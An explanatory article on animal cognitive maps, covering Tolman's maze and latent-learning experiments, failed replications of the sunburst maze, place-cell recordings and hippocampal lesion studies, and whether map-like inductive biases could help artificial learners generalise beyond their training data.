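# Cognitive maps in animals, and what place cells and grid cells suggest for the design of artificial learners

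## What is a cognitive map, and what is an inductive bias?

A cognitive map is a stored representation of how places relate to one another. An animal that has one can reach goals it was never rewarded for reaching, by routes it never practised. The American psychologist Edward Tolman made the term famous in 1948, after two decades of work on rats in mazes. Neuroscientists have since found cells in the mammalian brain whose firing follows the animal's position. Some artificial intelligence researchers want to build learning systems around similar maps. They hope these systems will cope better with situations their training did not cover.

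A maze that Tolman built with C. H. Honzik illustrates the idea. Three alleys lead from a starting point to food. Path 1 is the shortest and path 3 the longest, and paths 1 and 2 share their last stretch before the food. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) simulates the maze and describes the procedure. With every alley open, the rats come to prefer path 1. When a barrier then blocks the early part of path 1, they learn to go back to the junction and take path 2. On the test day, the barrier is moved to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 share. The rats run down path 1, meet the barrier and return to the junction.

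Suppose the rat has learned only a chain of turns, each strengthened by the food that followed it. Path 2 has always worked when path 1 failed, so the rat should take path 2 and run into the same barrier again. A rat that has stored how the alleys join should go directly to path 3, because the barrier blocks both of the shorter paths. Tolman and Honzik reported that their rats favoured path 3. The two kinds of rat would have behaved alike throughout training and differed only when they met the new barrier.

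### Routes, graphs and maps with distances

Researchers can't observe a cognitive map directly, so they define it by what it lets an animal do. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, describe it as an internal representation of places and their relationships that does not depend on where the animal is. It should let the animal head for a new goal, find a detour when the usual route is blocked, and take a shortcut across ground it has never crossed. These abilities require different amounts of stored information, and an animal could have one without the others.

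*From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) describes four kinds of spatial knowledge, from poorest to richest. The first is a list of routes, each a series of places with an action attached, such as turning left at the fountain and right at the church. Someone with only a list is lost once a familiar route closes. The second is a graph, which stores places as nodes and the passable ways between them as edges, so that pieces of different routes can combine into a new one. The third is a labelled graph, which adds rough local distances and angles that need not be consistent across the whole area. The fourth is survey knowledge, in which every place has a position in a single coordinate system, as on a printed map.

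A graph with no common coordinate system is enough to solve the detour in Tolman and Honzik's maze, as a simulation by Martinet and colleagues shows. A signal starts at the node for the food and spreads from neighbour to neighbour, weakening at every step. At the junction, the simulated rat takes the alley with the strongest signal. The barrier cuts an edge that paths 1 and 2 both need, so on the test day the signal can reach the junction only through path 3. The 40 simulated rats chose path 3 significantly more often than path 2.

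A true shortcut does require distances and directions. If one feeding site lies at the vector *a* from the nest and another at the vector *b*, the straight line from the second site to the first is *a* − *b*, which the animal can compute without having walked it. People are rather bad at this. In an earlier experiment by Chrastil and Warren, people explored a virtual hedge maze and then tried to walk straight from one object to another. Their average error was around 70 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. In the 2014 study, 32 people explored the same maze for ten minutes and then had to reach objects through its corridors, with a barrier in the way on 40 per cent of trials. In 90 per cent of the trials where they reached the object despite a barrier, they took a route they had not walked before, which rules out a list of routes as the explanation. They also tended to choose the shorter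 of two paths with equal numbers of junctions. A labelled graph can explain both results, but a graph without labels cannot explain the preference for shorter paths.

Whether a graph counts as a "cognitive map" depends partly on how the term is used. Chrastil and Warren take it to mean survey knowledge. *Metric information in cognitive maps* also applies it to graphs, provided that the animal can infer new routes from segments of old ones. The wider usage fits a definition based on abilities. Its drawback is that a successful detour is evidence that the animal has stored connections, but we learn little from it about coordinates, whereas the cells that have most interested machine-learning researchers look like part of a coordinate system.

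Some ways of learning fall between a map and a set of habits. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward how to act, a "model-free" agent stores how good each action is in each place. A "model-based" agent stores how places connect and searches those connections for a route. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of agent with 9 rats and 18 people on a square floor of 100 removable sections, which the experimenters rearranged into 25 layouts. Model-free agents lingered near new barriers and often failed to get round them. Model-based agents generally found better routes, but had to explore each new layout before their model of it was useful. The rats and people most resembled a third design, the successor representation, which stores which places tend to follow each place and records rewards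 separately. It gave the best fit on 60 per cent of the rats' trials and 70 per cent of the people's. Its predictions depend on how the agent has travelled in the past, so it adapts to a barrier faster than a habit does, but less well than a search through an accurate model. An experiment that rules out a chain of rewarded turns therefore still leaves several kinds of map possible.

### The brain regions and path integration

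The two brain regions that matter most for this subject are the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex. Many kinds of memory depend on the hippocampus, which lies deep in the brain. The entorhinal cortex is next to it, and *The Map's Design* (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025) describes it as the main junction between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex. The paper also reports a proposal that the lateral part of the entorhinal cortex carries information about objects and cues outside the animal, while the medial part carries information about the animal itself, including its position.

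Most of what researchers know about these regions comes from recording single neurons. Experimenters implant very fine wires that pick up the brief electrical pulses ("spikes") of nearby cells, while a camera tracks the animal as it walks. They then mark the animal's position at each spike on a plan of the floor, which shows where the cell fires. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires mainly in one or a few parts of an environment. A grid cell, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many locations that form a repeating triangular pattern.

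An animal can also keep track of where it is without any landmarks, by adding up its own movements. This is path integration, an idea that goes back to Charles Darwin. Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* wander for more than 1,000 metres over featureless salt pans and then head home in a straight line. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, put the task in one expression:

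*g*(*x*) → *g*(*x* + Δ*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the brain's code for the position *x*. After a step Δ*x*, the brain has to replace that code with the one for the new position.

Path integration alone does not give an animal a map. The ant needs only a running total of its movements, and errors in that total build up. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone imagine a squirrel that loses track of its heading as it zigzags to escape a predator. To find its apple tree again, it needs landmarks and a record of how they lie relative to one another. An animal can build such a record from the distances and directions that path integration supplies. In *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, mice learned two food locations from a fixed starting point with only their own movement to guide them, and then ran almost directly from one location to the other. Three of the mice had already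 made that trip in the opposite direction, so they needed only to reverse a known vector.

The main dates are these:

- 1929: Hugh Blodgett published evidence of latent learning in rats, meaning learning that happens without reward and shows only when it becomes useful.
- 1948: Tolman published "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men".
- 1971: John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported place cells.
- 2005: May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and their co-workers reported grid cells.
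- 2014: O'Keefe received half of the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and the Mosers the other half, for what the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) called "a positioning system in the brain".
- 2022: Richard Gardner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the joint activity of a group of grid cells lies on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

### Two rules that fit the same data

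The barrier in the maze is one instance of a problem that every learner faces. If a child has only ever added numbers below 57, her experience fits addition and "quus" equally well. Quus is the philosopher Saul Kripke's name for a rule that gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 60 plus 70, the child would answer 130 if she had learned addition and 5 if she had learned quus. Children go on with addition, and He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, use the example to ask what in the brain makes them do so.

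Whatever settles it is an inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines this as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the observed data. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines it more strictly as the smallest set of assumptions *B* that, together with the training data *D* and a new input *x*, lets us deduce the learner's prediction. For the child, *D* is the sums she has seen, and *B* has to contain something that rules out quus.

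Every learner needs such assumptions. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) bases this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any learning algorithm will generalise better on some kinds of data than on others. A learner needs fewer examples when its bias suits the problem, but an unsuitable bias can rule out the right answer however many examples there are.

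In machine learning, the training distribution is the range of cases that the training examples come from and how often each kind of case occurs. The usual test uses new examples from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing correctly on kinds of input that the training data did not contain, which is much harder to achieve.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that kept to this pattern. When the researchers broke the pattern, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use location and ignore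 shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on more pictures of the same sort could not have shown which of these rules it had learned.

That network was fully connected, meaning that every unit in one layer had its own connection to every unit in the next, so it could treat each corner of the picture differently. A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image recognition, applies one small filter with the same connection strengths at every position in the image. If a star moves across the picture, the filter's response moves with it and is otherwise unchanged, apart from effects at the edges. When later layers pool the responses over all positions, the network's output hardly depends on where the star was. Geirhos and colleagues remark that such a network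 would avoid the location shortcut by design. The designer has built in a symmetry of the visual world, that an object stays the same when it moves, so the network does not have to learn it from examples. This symmetry would be a handicap if the task were to report which corner the star is in.

A cognitive map can be seen as an inductive bias. The rat's training trials fit both a ranking of turns and a layout of alleys, and a brain disposed to store layouts will generalise from the layout rather than the ranking when the rat meets the new barrier.

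### The proposal in three claims

Many researchers now hope to apply this to machines. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) predicts that the study of cognitive maps will yield "insights for design of more adaptable artificial agents". Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, treat the cognitive map as roughly a world model of space, meaning a model of the hidden state of the surroundings and of how actions change it. They discuss whether brain systems of this kind could inform the design of robots. The strongest claim comes from He and Wu, who argue that any learner that has a finite memory and generalises without limit needs a memory made of repeating cycles. They identify those cycles with the brain's grid cells.

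Arguments of this kind run together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. The behavioural claim: animals generalise to new goals and routes because they hold relational maps.
2. The neural claim: place cells and grid cells show the form that those maps take.
3. The design claim: artificial learners given maps of that form will generalise further beyond their training data than learners without them.

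Each claim needs different evidence. Mazes can test the behavioural claim, but a rat that finds every detour might be using a graph stored in a way that has little to do with grid cells. The neural claim needs recordings and experiments that test whether disturbing the cells changes what the animal can do. Even a well-supported neural claim might not help an engineer. Dorrell and Whittington conclude from their review that grid cells give an accurate code for position that supports path integration. If that is all they do, a grid may be excellent for tracking position but of no special use for learning arithmetic. The design claim could hold even if the biology behind it is wrong, because it depends on whether machines with the built-in structure do better than comparable machines without it on inputs outside their training distribution.

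## What did Tolman's maze experiments show?

The behavioural claim began as one side of a dispute about what a rat learns in a maze. Everyone agreed that rats make fewer wrong turns with practice. Most American psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century explained this by stimulus-response theory, in which what the rat senses at a junction becomes linked to a movement, and food that follows the movement strengthens the link. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes a favourite analogy of the time, a telephone switchboard that connects signals from the senses to signals for the muscles. Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, who developed the theory furthest, wanted to calculate the exact probability of every response on every trial. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* lists the quantities they used as habit strength (the strength of the link), drive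 (how hungry or thirsty the animal is, for instance) and incentive (the pull of the reward).

Tolman thought the brain worked more like a map room than a telephone exchange. In his view, the rat turns what it senses into a rough map of routes and surroundings, which determines what it does next. He enjoyed teasing stimulus-response theorists. A former student quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning* remembered a lecture in which Tolman put an "O" for organism between the S for stimulus and the R for response, changed the R to a "B" for behaviour, and from then on spoke of the "SOB" theory.

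The two sides made different predictions about rats. If reward is what strengthens learning, a rat that finds no food should learn almost nothing about a maze. If a rat learns only movements, it should have no basis for choosing the right path among several it has never taken.

### Learning without food

Hugh Blodgett tested the prediction about food in 1929. He ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points and counted how often they entered a dead end. One group found food in the goal box at the end from the first day. The other two groups found the box empty and ate later in their home cages, until Blodgett began putting food in the box on day 3 for one group and day 7 for the other. While the box was empty, their errors hardly fell. Within a day or two of finding food, they did about as well as the first group.

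Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with three groups of hungry rats and a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units. Rats that found food in the maze every day improved steadily, while those that never found food improved only a little. The third group first found food on day 11 and until then behaved much like the rats that never found any. On day 12 they did as well as the rats that had always found food, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary of the data. *Tell me why* adds that they went on to run even faster.

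The late-fed rats improved too quickly for strengthening alone to explain. The food on day 11 came after their last turn of the day, so it could strengthen the turns of that one run, once. If strengthening were the whole explanation, they should have performed on day 12 like the always-fed rats on day 2, but they performed like the always-fed rats did on day 12. Hunger can't explain this by itself, because a rat can't work out which alleys are dead ends just by wanting food more. The late-fed rats must have learned that on the earlier runs, when they had little reason to use it.

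Stimulus-response theorists had a reply. The never-fed rats did improve slightly, and *Tell me why* puts this down to a small reward that every rat received: it got out of the maze. Hull's later theory also multiplied its quantities together. Simplified, it says:

tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Ten days of this weak reward might have made the habit of turning into the correct alley slightly stronger than the habit of turning into the dead end. With almost no incentive, the difference is tiny and the rat wanders. Food raises the incentive, which multiplies the difference, and the rat improves overnight. On this account, the rats had learned something before the food arrived, but they had not learned it without reward, and it was not a map.

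An experiment that Tolman reviewed in his 1948 paper is harder to explain in this way. Spence and Ronald Lippitt gave rats a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. During training the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and whichever arm they reached, their only reward was to rejoin other rats in a living cage. They made equal numbers of runs to each side. Then the experimenters made some of them hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial the hungry rats went left more often than right, and the thirsty rats did the reverse. Neither arm had brought a bigger reward during training, so a difference in habit strength is unlikely to explain their choices.

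In 1946 the same two experimenters reported a variant whose results went against Tolman. The rats were thirsty throughout training, drank in one arm and came across food in the other. When they were later hungry instead, they kept going to the water side. Perhaps a strong need narrows what an animal learns. Tolman listed excessive motivation among the conditions that leave an animal with a narrow map. If so, a theory that treats mapping as automatic has to explain this limit on latent learning.

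### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested the other prediction, about untried paths, in 1946. They trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, enter a short walled alley straight ahead, and turn left, right and right again onto a long runway with food at its end. A desk lamp behind the food shone back along the runway and was the only light in the room. Each rat made five full runs. For the test, the experimenters took away the food and most of the route, blocked the alley, and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table at intervals of 10 degrees. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

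A rat counted as having chosen a path when it ran to the end, 1.83 metres away. Three rats never chose. Of the other 53, 19 (36 per cent) took path 6, compared with the four or five expected by chance, and 17 per cent took path 1, at the far right. Kim (2022) reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that 9 per cent took path 2 and between 2 and 7.5 per cent took each of the remaining paths. A rat that had simply learned to head straight across the table should have taken path 9 or path 10, on either side of the blocked alley, but only 9.5 per cent of the rats took either one.

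The scoring was generous because it excluded the six leftmost paths, which all led away from the food. The room was too small for these paths to have their full length, so if a rat chose one, the experimenters counted its second choice instead. Duvelle and Grieves also point out that the rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose, and that every rat tried the blocked alley first. Rats bred to be good at mazes and rats bred to be bad at them took the shortcut about equally often.

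A rat could also have reached the right place without a map by heading for the lamp. Tolman and his co-authors foresaw this objection. They argued that the rat faced the lamp head on in the training runway but would have seen it about 50 degrees to one side from path 6. A rat that treated those two views as the same should also have been drawn to paths 5 and 7, but few rats took either.

The same reasoning counts against a map. Paths 5 and 7 also ended close to the food's old position, and they looked just like path 6. As Kim notes, critics argued as early as 1947 that rats steering by a map should have spread their choices around path 6. Path integration would have spread them too, because its errors build up. A sharp peak on one path out of twelve is therefore hard to explain on almost any theory. Chance is unlikely, since 19 rats chose the path. An unrecorded cue seems more plausible to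 me, partly because Tolman's own laboratory soon found such a cue in another maze. Ritchie reported a year later that rats there had been steering by their home cages, which stood in the same room, and that their performance changed dramatically when he removed the cages.

### Attempts to repeat it

In 1947, Gentry, Brown and Kaplan copied the maze and the training, except that they built the left-hand paths at full length. No rat took path 6, the shortcut. Moving the lamp or fitting a stronger bulb made no difference. Tolman and his co-authors had predicted that more training would lead more rats to take the shortcut, so Gentry's group gave some rats nine extra runs, but none of them took it. In 1958, Birch and Korn used short left-hand paths, as in the original maze, and still could not reproduce the result.

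In 1948 Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats for 11 days in a maze with eight junctions to make sure they knew the route, until the average rat made about one error in every three runs. When the route was then blocked, more than half of the rats took one of the paths beside it, although these pointed away from the food.

Young, Greenberg and Paton (1967), in *A reinvestigation of cognitive maps*, removed the visual cues. Their rats at first preferred the right-hand paths, which pointed towards the food, and so seemed to support Tolman. But the training route had more right turns than left turns. When the experimenters equalised the number of left and right turns and made the last turn a left, the preference disappeared, which suggests that the rats had learned a habit of turning right. Kim allows that Tolman could have objected that rats unable to see out of a maze have little to go by except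 their own turns. Turning habits do not account for the other sunburst results. Duvelle and Grieves looked across the studies for a bias towards the first turn of the training route and found none.

People also tend not to take the shortcut when no light marks the goal. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) asked 60 people to find a packet of crisps in a virtual-reality copy of Tolman's maze. After seven training runs, the participants chose among 18 new corridors. They were split into three groups of 20. The group trained and tested in even lighting mostly chose corridors near the blocked one. The second group had a light by the goal throughout, and their choices shifted towards it, with 20 per cent taking path 6. For the third group, the experimenters moved the light before the test, and choices again centred on the blocked corridor.

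| Experiment | Took the shortcut | Took a path beside the blocked route |
|---|---|---|
| Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947), original training | 0% | 37.5% |
| Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947), nine extra runs | 0% | 30% |
| Gentry, Brown and Lee (1948) | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wilson and Wilson, people without a lamp | 5% | 35% |

Duvelle and Grieves counted 47 sunburst experiments in 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in 17 per cent of them. In 32 per cent they favoured a path next to the old route, and in 26 per cent they favoured no path. The lamp is a weaker explanation than is often supposed, since subjects headed for a light more often than chance in only 6 per cent of experiments, all of them with people.

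None of this proves that rats lack maps. The test puts an animal in a maze that has changed drastically since its last visit, and many rats respond by exploring or by refusing to choose. In Wilson and Wilson's study, the participants' choice of path was a poor measure of what they knew. Most of them could afterwards draw a fairly accurate plan of the training maze, and on average they pointed to within about 30 degrees of the goal, but the quality of their drawings had almost no correlation with the paths they had chosen. The sunburst maze is a bad test of whether an animal has a map, so its one famous success is weak evidence, as are its failures.

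### What textbooks made of the results

Students rarely hear about any of this. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined how 48 introductory psychology textbooks from 1948 to 2004 treated latent learning, 21 of them published since 1999. He found several errors that persisted:

- The experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement.
- Behavioural theories could not account for the results.
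- B. F. Skinner was a stimulus-response theorist who held that learning requires reinforcement.
- Tolman's cognitive map is the only explanation left.

The books also tended to accept the map itself without question. A caption in a more recent textbook, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, still gives only Tolman's explanation for the drop in errors on day 12, that the rats had formed a map. Abramson (2013) makes a related complaint in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, arguing that textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourists and leave out later ones such as Hull and Tolman, whose theories allowed for processes between stimulus and response.

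Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman's 1948 paper did not break with behaviourism or announce that rats have maps in their heads, although it is usually said to have done both. On this reading, the map was a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, for the causes of behaviour that psychology could describe without waiting for physiology. Tolman had been drawing such diagrams since the early 1930s. He ended the 1948 paper by blaming "narrow" maps for war and racism, neither of which involves navigation, and he hardly mentioned the maps again.

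Tolman wrote in the paper that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain", which is awkward for Delmore, who takes the phrase as figurative. Tolman's early readers give Delmore some support. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl granted in 1954 that the experiments were a problem for stimulus-response theory, but complained that the maps were metaphors covering gaps in Tolman's own theory. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who revived the cognitive map in 1978 as a theory of the hippocampus, also said that Tolman did not seem to have meant a map in the brain. The rats' error curves are the same whatever Tolman meant, but a theory of brain maps that came 30 years later can't be used to support them.

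### Mice left alone in a labyrinth

Recent experiments let animals explore without training. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected each mouse's home cage to a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth branched six times, from one entrance to 64 dead ends. Ten mice were thirsty and could get a drop of water at one of the dead ends. Nine others had all they needed in their home cages. These nine spent 44 per cent of the night in the labyrinth, almost as much as the thirsty mice, which spent 47 per cent.

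The thirsty mice learned the route to the water, which took six correct choices in a row, after about ten rewards. At least five of them seemed to learn the wider labyrinth suddenly. One mouse had been collecting water efficiently for more than ten minutes when its long, direct runs to the water from distant parts of the labyrinth became five times as frequent. On their first long trip, mice also found their way home from the deepest level, usually by a different route from the one they had taken in.

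Thorough exploration doesn't show that an animal has a map, though. The mice explored the dead ends about 39 per cent as efficiently as a perfect searcher, compared with 23 per cent for random wandering. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a mouse with four simple turning preferences, such as going forward rather than back and alternating left and right turns. It reached about 87 per cent of the real animals' efficiency with no memory of where it had been. Because the well-watered mice never had to find anything later, we can't tell from their night in the labyrinth how much they had learned.

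*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022) comes closer to Tolman's question. Mice explored a new arena with more than one route to a shelter. When a threat came, they tended to flee by the shortest route, which they had learned before there was any threat. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a reconfigurable labyrinth in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning takes place before the first reward, as the mouse builds a model of its surroundings. Mutant mice with no hippocampus or neocortex could do the same tasks, but learned later because they explored less efficiently.

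### How much of a map does latent learning need?

An animal can learn a maze without food and still know nothing about distances or directions. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, show this with a simulation of the classic experiments. Their artificial rat uses a successor representation, and combines its separate records of places and rewards to work out the value *Q* of taking action *a* in place *s*:

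*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s′*, *a*) *R*(*s′*)

Here *M* is how often the rat can expect to visit each place *s′* afterwards, with later visits counting for less, and *R* is the reward at that place. While the maze is empty, *R* is zero everywhere, so every action has the same value. But the rat still learns *M* as it explores. Once food appears, a single change to *R* can alter the value of actions all over the maze. In the simulations, rats that had explored for 50 unrewarded trials reached the goal reliably sooner after the food appeared than rats that had food from the start.

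This model also explains why the kind of exploration matters. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters lifted them out wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the rats whose trips had ended at the future food site learned fastest. A plan of the corridors should have helped both groups about equally, but the successor representation reproduces the difference because it is shaped by past travel. Hull's followers would have pointed out that the fastest group had also always received a small reward, release from the maze, in the same place.

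Latent learning is good evidence that animals store connections between places before they have a use for that knowledge. A graph or a successor representation is enough to store those connections. Evidence that animals also store distances and directions has to come from true shortcuts or from the cells that track an animal's position.

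## What do place cells record, and does an animal need them to find its way?

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first evidence that cells in the hippocampus track an animal's position. They recorded 76 cells in rats moving about on a small platform. Eight of the cells fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing in one direction. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the hippocampus holds a map of space, but eight cells were little evidence for such a broad claim. Because the firing also depended on the direction the rat faced, each cell could have been responding to a particular view rather than to a place.

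Later recordings made that reading unlikely. In an open arena, a place cell usually fires in the same spot whichever way the rat is heading. It still fires there when experimenters remove some of the landmarks, so it does not depend on any one of them. If they rotate the landmarks together, the spot rotates too. The rat's own movements also update which cells fire.

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel built a theory on these cells in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They proposed that animals navigate in two ways. A "locale" system in the hippocampus stores a map with distances and directions, which the animal builds by exploring, without needing a reward. "Taxon" systems elsewhere in the brain store routes as steps, such as heading for a landmark or turning left at a junction. The theory predicts that an animal without a hippocampus can still learn a route but will struggle to reach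 a known place from a new starting point.

### Place fields, remapping and replay

The area where a place cell fires is its place field. In a box about a metre across, many place cells have a single field, but in larger spaces they often have several. Tamir Eliav and co-workers showed this in 2021 with bats flying along a 200-metre tunnel. The fields ranged from 0.6 to 32 metres in length, and two fields of the same cell could differ twentyfold in size.

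A cell with several fields can't by itself tell an observer where the animal is, but many cells together can. One standard method of decoding position is naive Bayes:

*P*(*x* | *a*) ∝ *P*(*x*) × *P*(*a*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *x*) × …

*a*₁ stands for whether the first cell is active now, *a*₂ for the second, and so on. The experimenter first measures how often each cell is active at each position *x* while the animal explores. The formula then gives the probability that the animal is at each position, given which cells are active now. This treats the cells as independent of one another at any given position, which is a simplification. If one cell has three fields, its activity leaves three likely positions, and the other cells usually rule out two of them.

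The shape of the space also affects how place cells fire. On a narrow track or in a maze with radiating arms, many place cells fire strongly in only one direction of travel, as *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task* notes. At junctions, firing can also depend on where the animal has come from and where it is about to go. The firing therefore looks more like a record of routes in these mazes than it does in an open arena.

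When the animal enters a different environment, its place cells remap. Some active cells stop firing, some silent cells start, and cells active in both places may have fields in unrelated positions, so two cells whose fields were side by side in the first room can have fields at opposite ends of the second. An animal therefore can't carry what it has learned about one room into another simply by relying on the same place cells to have neighboring fields. Grid cells, which supply part of the input to place cells, keep more of the arrangement of their fields relative to one another.

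A change of goal need not have the same effect. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, recorded neural activity in male rats in one maze with different sets of goals. This activity can be described as a point in a space with one axis for each recorded cell. The point moves as the rat walks, and a change of goals shifts it in a direction almost at right angles to those movements. The hippocampus can thus keep experiences with different goals separate while its maps of the maze stay aligned. The goal signal weakened when the experimenters silenced the nucleus reuniens, a region of the thalamus that connects the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus.

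A map that showed only the animal's present position would not help it choose a destination. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a logical problem, because an animal at place A that wants to go to B rather than C needs information about B and C before it sets out.

While a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, in the order in which the rat earlier crossed their fields. This replay can compress a run of several seconds into a fraction of a second, and it sometimes occurs in reverse order. Many of these sequences occur during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. Experiments have also found flexible representations of routes in rats that had to find their way around barriers. Replay might help animals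 decide where to go, but this is still disputed because a sequence that precedes a choice could be a by-product of the decision.

### Damaging, stimulating and silencing the hippocampus

Recordings alone can't show whether an animal needs its place cells. The oldest way to test this is to remove brain tissue, but early results were discouraging. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent 33 years training rats in mazes and cutting out pieces of their cortex, the brain's outer layer. He expected one of the cuts to erase the rats' memory of the route, but none did. According to *Just One Centimetre Deeper* (2022), he wrote in 1950 that he was sometimes tempted to conclude that "learning just is not possible".

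Damage to the hippocampus had a much clearer effect in a task that ruled out following a fixed route. *Place navigation impaired in rats with hippocampal lesions* (Morris, Garrud, Rawlins and O'Keefe, 1982) reports an experiment using what became known as the Morris water maze. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It starts from different points around the edge, so no single series of movements will work every time. Normal rats soon swam almost straight to the platform, and so did rats with damage only to the cortex above the hippocampus. Rats with hippocampal damage took much longer. When the experimenters removed the platform, these rats also didn't focus their search on the part of the pool where it had been. They still swam to a platform they could see, so they were able to swim and wanted to get out of the water.

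The water maze doesn't show which step goes wrong, because the rat has to know where the platform is, work out a course and keep to it. Poulter, Austen and colleagues (2019), in *En route to delineating hippocampal roles in spatial learning*, discuss a theory that the hippocampus is not required for "knowing where", only for getting there. The honeycomb maze makes these steps easier to study, because the rat chooses between two neighbouring platforms each time it moves. Rats with hippocampal damage are bad at learning this task too. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Honeycomb maze reveals role of hippocampus in navigation decisions* (2022), place cells in healthy rats form a vector-based representation that supports good choices on the way to the goal. If so, place cells help the animal get to its goal as well as recording where it is.

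One lesion result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the map always stays in the hippocampus. In *Preserved spatial memory after hippocampal lesions*, rats grew up in a complex environment before the experimenters damaged their hippocampi. The rats still remembered the environment's layout, and tests ruled out reliance on single cues, landmarks or particular routes. A rat may need its hippocampus to form a map, but need it much less to use one it has known for a long time.

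Researchers can test whether place cells can steer behaviour by stimulating them. In 2020, Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and their co-workers used light to activate small groups of place cells in mice running through a virtual corridor. Activating cells that normally fired at the rewarded location made the mice more likely to behave as though they had reached it. The mice ran with their heads fixed in place, so the experiment tested where they expected a reward in the corridor, not how they would find a new route.

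Mice normally return to a place where they have received cocaine. In *Recoding a cocaine-place memory engram to a neutral engram in the hippocampus*, Trouche, van de Ven and colleagues silenced the hippocampal cells that were active in that place. Other cells, quiet until then, became active, and the mice lost their preference. The experiment links hippocampal activity to an animal's preference for a place, but an animal can prefer a place without knowing how it relates to other places.

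### Silencing at the moment of choice

A study by Gobbo, Morris and colleagues comes closer to testing the map itself. The researchers hid a food pellet in one of six sand-filled wells in a square arena, and changed the well from day to day. Each day a rat had several chances to learn which well held the food, and 90 minutes later it had to find that well again.

The researchers trained the rats on two versions of the task. In the allocentric version, a rat started from different sides of the arena, so it had to remember the well's position relative to its surroundings. In the egocentric version, it started every trial of the day from the same box, so it could repeat the same movements. Both versions required a new memory every day, and the rats' performance leveled off in about 12 sessions on either one.

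Several tests showed that the groups relied on different information. When curtains hid the room outside the arena, allocentric rats searched almost at random, while egocentric rats did as well as before. Egocentric rats also coped when the experimenters rotated the start and the goal by 180 degrees. Allocentric rats could find the correct well from a start box they had not used during that day's learning trials, which they could not have done by remembering one set of movements.

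Tiny microscopes on the rats' heads recorded cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, during the ten seconds before each trial. Cells that normally fired at one of the distant wells were already active while the rat waited in the start box. In allocentric rats most of this activity represented a single well, but in egocentric rats it often represented two or more. Even on the day's first learning trial, when no rat could know where the food was, the cells for the well the rat would visit first were more active than expected by chance, which suggests a plan rather than a memory of reward. The recordings were too slow to show whether the cells fired in the rapid sequences of replay.

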